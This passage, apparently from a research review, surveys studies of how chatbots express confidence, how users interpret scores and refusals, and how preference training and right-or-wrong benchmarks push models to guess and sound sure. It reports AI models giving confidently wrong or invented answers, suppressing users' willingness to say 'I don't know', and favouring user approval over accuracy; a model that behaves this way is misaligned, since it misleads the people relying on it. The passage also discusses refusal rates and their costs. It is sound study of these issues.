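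Since each person saw only one exchange, the experiment can't show what repeated confident errors do. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confidently wrong predictions reduced trust over many later interactions. When the errors affected one type of input, trust fell for that type. These findings are a good reason to avoid overconfidence, but it doesn't follow that a system should understate its confidence.

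*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of an AI system understating its confidence. The 126 participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw the system's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

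| Average stated confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of adopting the advice | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

The overconfident system led people to accept more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more right advice. Both kinds of miscalibration removed much of the benefit of good calibration. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident system noticed that it was underconfident, and only 26% of those with the overconfident system noticed that it was overconfident. Average trust was about the same in all three groups, so a trust questionnaire like the one Warren and colleagues used would not have detected either harm.

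In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people feedback on each practice question and told them whether the system was overconfident or underconfident. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated system now recognised the problem. But people who learned that the system was underconfident also trusted its predictions less than people who didn't get this help (4.42 compared with 4.99), when they should have trusted them more. The help did not significantly improve their final accuracy. People may take any fault in the confidence scores as a sign that the whole system is poor.

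As with false alarms, whether a cautious label is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The slightly larger fall in trust after a confident answer is a poor guide to that harm.

### Learning what a score is worth

Miscalibration matters less if people can learn that a system is right about 70% of the time when it says "60%". Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether 200 people could learn this kind of relationship. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched moving dots for a second and saw an AI system's claim about which colour was most common, with a confidence score. They then judged whether the claim was right and immediately learned the outcome. The colours were equally common, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the scores related to correctness.

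The system was "right" half the time. In the standard version, confidence scores above 50% usually accompanied right answers. The overconfident version showed higher scores for both right and wrong answers, and the underconfident version showed lower scores for both. In the reversed version, scores were higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

| Version | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
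|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted well to a system that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. The reversed version was much harder to adjust to, and 44% of its users never learned to judge it well, compared with less than 15% for the other versions.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If the system states confidence $c$, the user believes its chance of being right is $v$, where

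$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is the user's baseline trust in the system and $w$ is how strongly the user responds to its scores. After each round, the user compares the outcome $g$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) with $v$ and adjusts both:

$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha_b(g-v),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w(g-v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The learning rates, $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$, set the size of each adjustment and can differ after right and wrong answers. When the score is 50%, the second term in the first equation is zero, so people's estimate of the chance that the system is right depends only on $b$. People began with $b$ at about 0.6, so they took "50%" to mean a 65% chance of being right. By the last round, $b$ was about −1.9 for the overconfident system, so they took its "50%" to mean about a 13% chance. For the underconfident system, $b$ was about 2.5, which corresponds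 to about a 92% chance.

With the reversed system, successful learners ended with a negative $w$, so they took high confidence as a bad sign. The others ended with $w$ near zero, which means they had stopped using the scores.

Real chatbots are much harder to learn from. The scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99, far better than Yona and colleagues found for models answering factual questions. Users also rarely get immediate feedback, and what they learn about one model may not apply to another. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) asked small models to score educational assessments and state their confidence. Gemini Lite averaged 98% confidence on cases where human raters disagreed, while GPT Nano averaged only 82% on cases where they agreed, so a user who had learned to interpret GPT Nano's scores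 would badly misread Gemini Lite's.

Taking the scores at face value can be worse. *VIALS* (2026) tested how well models interpret difficult life-science images and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Answers rated 4 or 5 were more accurate than the rest, usually by 6 to 20 percentage points, but even the best model got only 30% of those high-confidence answers right.

Without feedback, people may not even learn that an assistant is always wrong. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, students discussed four reasoning questions with a language model that argued for either the right answer every time or the wrong answer every time. In both cases, the model then argued for the wrong answer on a fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly and very confidently.

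| | Persuaded by a model that had been right | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each question | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference without feedback could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the wrong model as making more errors, but it persuaded them on the final question about as often as the right one (89% and 90%). They seem to have been somewhat suspicious of the model without acting on it.

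Trust usually started high and fell when feedback exposed errors. The models showed no confidence scores and were instructed to persuade, so they were harder to resist than an ordinary assistant. Still, the result fits Sah and colleagues' finding that feedback limits the influence of confident human advisers. It also suggests that a miscalibrated label could mislead someone for a long time if the outcomes never become clear, as often happens with historical or personal questions.

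### What people take "85% confident" to mean

Someone who can't learn from feedback has to rely on what the score appears to mean. The people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed gave it several meanings, and each would lead to different behaviour:

| Meaning of "85% confident" | What a user would probably do |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Act on it if a mistake would be cheap, and check it otherwise |
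| 85% of the answer's content is right | Accept the main point and look for a faulty detail |
| 85% of the answer comes from its source | Judge whether the source is reliable |
| The system has already checked the answer | Skip further checks |

For a drug dose, the second meaning could be dangerous, because a user might assume that the 15% concerns some minor remark when the error is in the dose itself. The third could falsely reassure a user if the system has accurately copied a bad source. The fourth gives users no reason to check. One interviewee said that high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

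Several people switched between meanings during their interview, so discussing the score for longer did not settle what it meant to them. The interviews covered only eight people, all aged 16 to 29, so it is unclear how common each meaning is among chatbot users.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but percentages produced the least trust in the experiment. This may be because a number makes the remaining doubt harder to ignore. One interviewee wanted 100% for a question about his health. To him, "85%" might sound worse than "high confidence", although the researchers used both for the same level.

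Warren and colleagues propose telling users what a score measures and how the system calculated it. Their experiment couldn't test whether this helps, because participants saw only a screenshot. The plain labels came with the words "Learn more", but participants couldn't open an explanation.

### Marking the doubtful part of an answer

The interviewees also suggested highlighting the parts of an answer that need checking. This would make the second meaning in the table harmless, because users could see which part was in doubt. It could also save them time, since they would not have to check everything.

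However, none of the displays in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues improved accuracy. Shading uncertain words made people agree more often with both right answers (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and wrong ones (from 51.7% to 57.3%). Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

Scores for each reasoning step reduced web searches and lowered people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the scores as a substitute for outside checks. A single score for the whole answer lowered confidence slightly, to 4.09, and did not clearly change how often people searched.

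These results do not isolate the effect of finer marking, because the displays also differed in other ways. The word scores came from the model's internal probabilities, while the model generated the other scores as text. The displays also looked different: shaded text for words, an interactive diagram for steps and a bar for the whole answer. The diagram may have led participants to search less because it looked thorough, whatever its scores. Some participants also said they didn't understand how the system determined its certainty, a complaint Warren and colleagues also heard in their interviews.

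### How often people check

In the survey of 1,000 chatbot users, 94.7% said they checked answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. They most often looked for more information online or read the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common checks, even though 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice.

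Checking sources takes effort, and one interviewee said she probably wouldn't do it in a rush. Chatbot answers also often give no source to open. Biswas and Lin's software flagged language that invoked research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of the chatbot answers they studied, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The software sometimes flagged other language by mistake, and correcting for that lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, still 16 times the share with an address.

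Checking was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users checked or challenged the chatbot in over 70% of those replies. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help were in this group, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. Technical users often find out quickly whether a suggestion works, which may explain part of the gap. In technical conversations, users were slightly more likely to question hedged answers than unhedged ones, and less likely to contradict them outright. They may take a hedge as an invitation to work through the problem with the chatbot.

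In *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, counted signs of careful use in 9,830 conversations. Users checked important facts in 8.7% of them and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%. These low figures are compatible with the survey, since people can check some answers without checking in most conversations, and the chat doesn't show their web searches. But survey respondents may also overstate how careful they are.

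Anthropic also found that fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common when Claude produced an "artifact", a finished product such as a document or code. An artifact's polish may make it seem more reliable, much as Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence. However, people who ask for a document or a program may have fewer facts to check, or may test the result after leaving the chat.

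## Systems that decline to answer

An unsure system can also decline to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that people were less satisfied with such refusals than with false answers, though the refusals made little difference to their overall opinion of the system.

### True answers, invented answers and refusals

The 599 participants, all in the United States, each read 18 replies to general questions, such as whether you should wash chicken before cooking it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the replies in advance. Some were true, some were false, and some were refusals ("I'm unable to answer that question"). To produce the false replies, the researchers told the models to change important facts but keep the answer believable.

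One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two each, and two groups saw four each. In each pair, one group got no reason for the refusals, and the other was told either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and at the end rated the whole system on the same scale.

| | No refusals | Two, no reason | Two, with reason | Four, no reason | Four, with reason |
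|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with true answers | 3.78 | 3.75 | 3.77 | 3.75 | 3.78 |
| Satisfaction with invented answers | 2.97 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 3.03 | 3.09 |
| Satisfaction with refusals | – | 1.23 | 1.91 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Average over all 18 replies | 3.38 | 3.13 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 2.98 |
| Overall rating of the system | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.32 | 3.21 | 3.22 |

People could partly tell invented answers from true ones, rating the true ones about 3.9 out of 5 for accuracy and the invented ones about 3.1. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy, and that people value a definite answer even if it is less reliable.

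This result doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know is false to no answer. An accuracy rating of 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so participants probably believed some of the invented answers and were unsure about others. A stricter test would compare refusals only with answers that the same person rated as inaccurate.

Participants also finished rating before they learned that some answers were invented. Trust fell sharply at that point in Warren and colleagues' experiment, so satisfaction with an invented answer might also fade quickly.

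Participants approved of refusing in principle. At the end of the study, they agreed, with an average rating of 4.12 out of 5, that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information. People can be annoyed by a refusal and still prefer it to the risk of a false answer.

### When a reason helps

When a system refused to answer twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, the rise was from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance. Giving a reason had a clearly larger effect when refusals were rare. But even rare refusals with a reason scored more than a point lower than invented answers.

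Nahar and colleagues suggest that a reason can excuse an occasional refusal but can't make up for repeated failures to answer. The wording of the reasons may also have contributed. There were only two, so people who saw four refusals read each reason twice, and the reasons may have begun to look like stock excuses. The researchers themselves had also assigned the reasons to questions, so neither was specific to the question. A system that named the two conflicting sources might do better.

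### Rating one reply and rating the whole system

The overall rating averaged 13 items, including how competent, trustworthy, likable and useful the system seemed and whether people intended to use it. It did not differ significantly among the five groups. The group that saw no refusals rated the system 0.09 points higher than the other four groups did on average, with a margin of error of about 0.19 points. Refusals may therefore harm a system's reputation, but probably not much. An average of so many items could also hide a split between trust and willingness to use the system, like the one in Kim and colleagues' study.

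This matters because developers use people's judgements of individual replies to train models. Suppose a model tries to maximise satisfaction with each reply, and has a chance $p$ of being right if it guesses. With the ratings for the group that saw two refusals with reasons, guessing is better whenever

$$3.77\,p+2.99\,(1-p)>1.91.$$

This is true even when $p$ is zero, so a model trained only on these ratings would never refuse, however inaccurate its answers were. Satisfaction would fall even if a system refused only questions it would otherwise get wrong. If the system that gave nine true and nine invented answers had refused four of the questions it got wrong, its average satisfaction would have fallen from 3.38 to about 2.99.

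Rating the whole system would avoid this penalty for refusals, but Nahar and colleagues' results don't suggest that refusals would raise the rating either. Refusals replaced equal numbers of true and invented answers, so half of the remaining answers in every group were still invented, and the systems that refused were no more reliable when they did answer. People might well give a higher overall rating to a system whose refusals replaced mostly false answers, but this experiment couldn't show whether they would.

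Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusals make a system seem more careful, so that people put more faith in the answers it does give. The answers of systems that refused seemed no more accurate or confident than those of the system that always answered. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that users don't automatically see caution as good judgement. But under the same design, the refusals did not reflect good judgement, and participants who noticed that many of the remaining answers were doubtful had no reason to trust them more.

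### People who want a definite answer

Before the task, participants rated how well six statements described them, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". The ratings measured their need for a definite answer, which psychologists call the need for cognitive closure. Participants were about 1.9 points less satisfied with individual refusals than with answers, whether this need was weak or strong.

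People with a strong need for a definite answer gave the system that never refused an overall rating of 3.64, compared with an average of about 3.23 for the systems that did. People with a weak need gave ratings of 3.06 and 3.30, though that difference could be due to chance. The two groups may therefore react in opposite ways, which would explain why refusals had no effect on average.

People with a strong need for a definite answer were also worse at telling true answers from invented ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than invented ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a weak need. So a system that always answers may most often mislead the users who would like it most. Nahar and colleagues advise developers not to lower their standards for these users, and suggest fuller explanations and clearer next steps instead.

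### How refusals affect later advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people follow an AI system's advice after it has declined to give any, which satisfaction ratings don't show. In the study, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For one group, the system showed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. These participants knew beforehand that it would give advice only when it judged its input to be useful. The other group received advice every time. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the recommended choice on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

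| | Always advised | Sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated financial experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

"Experts" here are the roughly 30% of people who rated their own financial skills highest. The effect of declining differed significantly between the experts and the others, although the small fall among the others could be due to chance. People's beliefs about their skill mattered more than the quality of their own first choices.

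Declining to answer seems to have kept experts willing to accept advice rather than made them more willing. Among experts whose first choice was poor, the two groups accepted advice about equally often before the first refusal (57% and 61%). Afterwards, acceptance fell to 41% in the group that always got advice and was 67% in the group whose system sometimes declined.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing advice against one's own opinion. Experts reported less mental effort when the system sometimes declined to answer (2.14 compared with 2.64 out of 5). But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, compared with the 15-point difference in the table, so most of the effect is unexplained.

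One possibility is that needless disagreement put the experts off. When the AI declined to answer one group, it recommended a good option to the other, even to experts who had already chosen a different good one. The researchers checked for this and found that experts who met more disagreement did not accept less advice, but with only 115 experts across both groups, the check could easily have missed a moderate effect.

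As in Nahar and colleagues' study, declining did not make people more confident in the advice the system did give. The researchers again chose the refusals at random, and participants never learned which advice was good. A real system would decline mainly when unsure, though it would also decline some questions it could have answered. Over time, users who saw how its answers turned out could learn whether its refusals were a sign that the answers it did give were reliable.

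### Offering something besides a refusal

Neither experiment let people respond to a refusal by asking again. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals in everyday work with AVA, an assistant that uses World Bank reports to answer questions. When the reports don't support an answer, AVA replies "I don't know", briefly explains why, and suggests a rewording or a related topic.

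Most of the 20 users interviewed welcomed the system's refusals to answer. They worked in policy and research, where a made-up figure could be embarrassing, and several saw the refusals as a sign of honesty. One called "I don't know" "half of the answer to what I am looking for", because it could point to a gap in the research. Others reworded their question and tried again. But one found the phrase "I don't know" rude, and another said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google".

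The experiments couldn't capture this last reaction because their participants had no rival system to turn to. It may also be more common than the interviews suggest, since people who gave up on AVA after a few refusals were unlikely to volunteer for an interview. Early on, when AVA had only about 50 reports, it declined 40% to 70% of questions. That fell to less than 10% after the library grew to more than 4,000. Adding sources probably helped users more than any rewording of the refusals could have.

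Some users wanted AVA to offer related information when it had no exact match. Evidence for this idea comes from research on how systems refuse requests for potentially harmful information. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated different ways of handling such requests. Giving general information without the details needed to act on it reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The models studied rarely did this on their own, and reward models, which score replies during training, undervalued these partial answers.

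People may respond differently when a system lacks information than when it withholds it. But even a system that lacks the information could often give a partial answer. A chatbot that can't determine the year the Suez Canal opened could still say it was in the second half of the 19th century.

### People's own willingness to say "I don't know"

If an AI system gives a false answer when it should decline, its users may also stop admitting what they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Only some participants could consult an AI system.

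The researchers picked questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Its answers were fluent and unhedged. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people with AI declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Paid participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

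| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, unpaid (repeat) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, paid, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice always shown, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice always shown, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

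People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers to questions they would have left blank. Many people seem to have copied it. By the researchers' marking scheme, about two of the 18 prepared AI answers were acceptable, so someone who copied them all would score about 11%. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

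People were also much more confident in their answers with AI. In one experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it among unpaid participants, and 37.7 and 73.5 among paid participants.

Payment helped somewhat. Paid participants asked for advice less often (4.93 times instead of 5.44 in the first paid experiment, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the second), and those with AI got 5 to 7 percentage points more answers right. In the last experiment, participants could not avoid seeing the advice, so those who were paid must have rejected it more often. Payment had no clear effect on how often people with AI declined in the first paid experiment, but in the other two they declined about six percentage points more often when paid. The researchers expected AI to weaken the effect of payment on declining but found no evidence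 that it did.

Even with payment, people with AI declined to answer far too rarely. At the rates in the experiment with reminders, they would lose about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, following it can't have been a sensible use of a reliable tool. But participants didn't know it was wrong. People are also right to stop saying "I don't know" after looking up a fact in a good encyclopedia. If participants had found chatbots reliable before, it was reasonable for them to become more willing to answer, though perhaps not to be 76% confident about the colour of a turtle. The researchers acknowledge they did not test whether people decline as rarely when the advice is usually right. Newer models do better on these questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5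 Flash got most right, although all three were wrong about the car one character drives.

The experiments don't show what happens when the AI declines to answer, because it was there to supply answers. People might become more comfortable saying "I don't know" themselves, or they might go back to guessing or ask another chatbot. Wolczynski and colleagues' study can't settle this, because its participants had to choose an option each time. Adding a group whose AI declines to answer the film questions would test this directly. If that group said "I don't know" about as often as people without AI, it would suggest that a refusal at least doesn't make people less cautious.

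## Why models are trained to sound sure, and the rules meant to correct it

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's choices between replies, so a chatbot can learn not to hedge if the people choosing dislike hedges. Ratings that would teach it never to refuse can have the same effect.

### From raters' choices to a model's habits

Developers first train a language model to continue text from a huge collection of writing, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores replies, and then adjust the chatbot to produce more high-scoring replies. If raters choose unhedged replies slightly more often than hedged ones, the reward model will tend to score unhedged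 replies higher, and the chatbot will learn to drop the hedge even if nobody decided that it should sound sure.

*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on this process, asserts that raters penalise replies that admit uncertainty, but offers no measurements. Zhou and colleagues had already measured this bias in *Relying on the Unreliable*, using four public sets of preference data. Raters favoured plain statements, and chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%), so raters did not favour emphatic wording either.

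This is a small bias, but a reward model trained on these data had a much larger one. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Developers usually fit reward models so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters would choose reply A over reply B:

$$P(A\text{ chosen over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

With a gap of 5.89 points, the plain statement should win 99.7% of the time. The comparison is rough because Zhou and colleagues scored only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", but it suggests that a weak preference among people can become a nearly absolute one in a reward model.

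The chatbots of the time fit this account. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version fine-tuned on examples used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version trained with human feedback did the reverse. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues also asked nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to answer four-option questions and say how certain they were. On average, answers with expressions of certainty were wrong 47% of the time, and answers with hedges 68% of the time. The hedges were therefore somewhat informative, but answers expressed with certainty were still right only about half the time. Models have become far more accurate since, so the 47% figure is out of date.

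False certainty also did more lasting harm than needless doubt in a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran. In each of 50 rounds, players decided whether to rely on an AI system's answer and then learned whether they had decided well. During the first 20 rounds, the system expressed certainty in five wrong answers for one group and hedged five right answers for another.

| | Good decisions in the first 20 rounds (five misleading) | Good decisions in the last 30 rounds |
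|---|---|---|
| Certain but wrong | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged but right | 66% | 98% |

Players whose system always used the right wording averaged 97%. Players who had seen needless hedges did just as well once the wording was accurate, but those who had seen false certainty did not fully recover. Each group had only about 25 players, but the result fits the earlier finding that five confident errors can reduce trust over many later interactions.

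### Do newer reward models still penalise hedges?

Reward models have improved since 2023, but they still penalise hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one that then led a major ranking. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Their standard for a good reward model was the order

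$$r(\text{right})\ \ge\ r(\text{right, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong}).$$

All five models broke the rule by scoring unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in scoring the right answer above a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

Fein and colleagues then reduced the bias without retraining the models. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, and calculates the score from it. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference as the direction, $\mathbf{p}$, in which hedging shifts them. They scaled $\mathbf{p}$ to length 1 and subtracted that component from every reply before scoring:

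$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the component completely. After this change, each model scored plain answers above hedged ones on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and did the reverse on the others. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

The same method worked less reliably on confidence labels. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the label a model scored highest correlated with the answer's correctness. Removing the whole component raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which had apparently been using the labels sensibly. Removing half of it did no harm in any of the five models. The researchers did not train chatbots with the corrected reward models,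 so it is unclear how much the chatbots' wording would change.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach and corrects for whichever superficial traits most affect the scores on a given set of replies. These traits include confidence, length and agreement with the user. Across five reward models, the method raised accuracy on three tests of such biases by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. These gains come from correcting several traits, so they don't show how much of the bias against hedges the method removes.

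Some automated judges have the opposite bias. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) reworded 96 answers to questions about images, changing "there is" to "there appears to be" and adding openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". The claims stayed the same, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all scored the new versions higher. Gemini's average, for example, rose from 2.38 to 2.58. Because they made both changes at once, the hedges may not account for all of the increase.

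But a model trained on AI judges' choices used 2.3 times as many hedges as it had before training. The replies the judges preferred contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the ones they rejected. Training on preferences can therefore teach a model to hedge too much as well as too little.

The difference between the two kinds of hedge may explain the conflict. "I'm not entirely sure" describes the speaker, while "there appears to be" describes the picture, much like Gaertig and Simmons's distinction between an unsure adviser and uncertain advice. The instructions may matter too, since a judge looking for invented details has reason to reward caution. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models favour vague statements more than people do. If reward models give lower scores to "I'm not sure" but higher scores to vagueness, they could encourage an unhelpful kind of caution, with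 answers that commit to little and don't show which part is doubtful. No experiment has tested both preferences in the same reward models.

Better reward models would not solve the problem if the human choices they are trained on do not reliably favor accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy above agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to change its answers to factual questions, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% without the instruction. Yet people who used it in discussions and writing tasks found it less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than the ordinary version. The instruction concerned disagreement rather than hedging, but raters who dislike contradiction would pass that dislike on to a reward model just as raters who dislike hedging would.

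### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Raters put pressure on models to answer, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tests developers use to compare models add to it by rewarding guessing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026.

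Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with the newly trained model, before any rating or testing. A model that produces only true statements must, in effect, tell true statements from plausible false ones. They prove that a newly trained model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays are hard to sort because, unlike grammar, they follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

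Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. If $q$ is the chance that an answer is right, guessing earns $q$ points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns whenever $q$ is above zero.

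A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, the expected score for answering is

$$q-\lambda(1-q),$$

which is above zero only when $q>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the test should therefore set $\lambda=t/(1-t)$. The expected score is then

$$q-\frac{t}{1-t}(1-q)=\frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

For $t=0.75$, the 2025 paper's formula gives a penalty of $0.75/0.25=3$ points, although the paper itself gives 2. The table shows the expected score for answering. "I don't know" always scores 0.

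| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Even a small penalty can change which model ranks higher. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

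| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. With a penalty of 1 or 3 points, both models score below a program that declines every question. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it chose to answer, so it guessed too often for a user who wants answers that are more likely right than wrong.

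This argument is a better explanation of why models guess than of why they sound sure. A grader looking for the year 1869 will usually accept "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1869", so hedging doesn't change the score on such a test, and raters' preferences determine the wording.

### Which tests penalise errors

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MuSR, SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and the hardest part of MATH. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies from 1 to 10, and even there an admission of ignorance might score below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues still described right-or-wrong scoring as the prevailing practice. They want test results to include calibration as well.

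Some newer tests do penalise errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts four points for a wrong answer, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. The systems are not told about the penalty, because the aim is to measure how often products decline to answer in ordinary use.

Kalai and colleagues would instead state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A developer can't fairly complain about a confidence threshold that the model was given, and one model can do well at every threshold if it adjusts to each. The researchers would also change the scoring of well-known tests rather than add new ones, since developers can ignore a separate test for false statements if the main rankings still reward guessing. Some exams for people have also penalised wrong answers, including India's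 engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Telling recent models how wrong answers will be penalized often raises their scores, but it can also lower them. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave eight models pairs of problems, one sound and one flawed. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost nine, and "cannot solve" scored zero. In 16 comparisons across two families of problems, stating this rule raised the score in 12, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from −109 to a perfect 18 on one family, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from a perfect 20 to 11 on the other. The rule also tells models that "cannot solve" is an acceptable reply, and that hint may explain more of the improvement than the size of the penalty does.

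### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Developers could also train models to follow whatever confidence threshold the user sets. An early attempt failed because the model declined to answer about equally often at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the arithmetic of a common training method.

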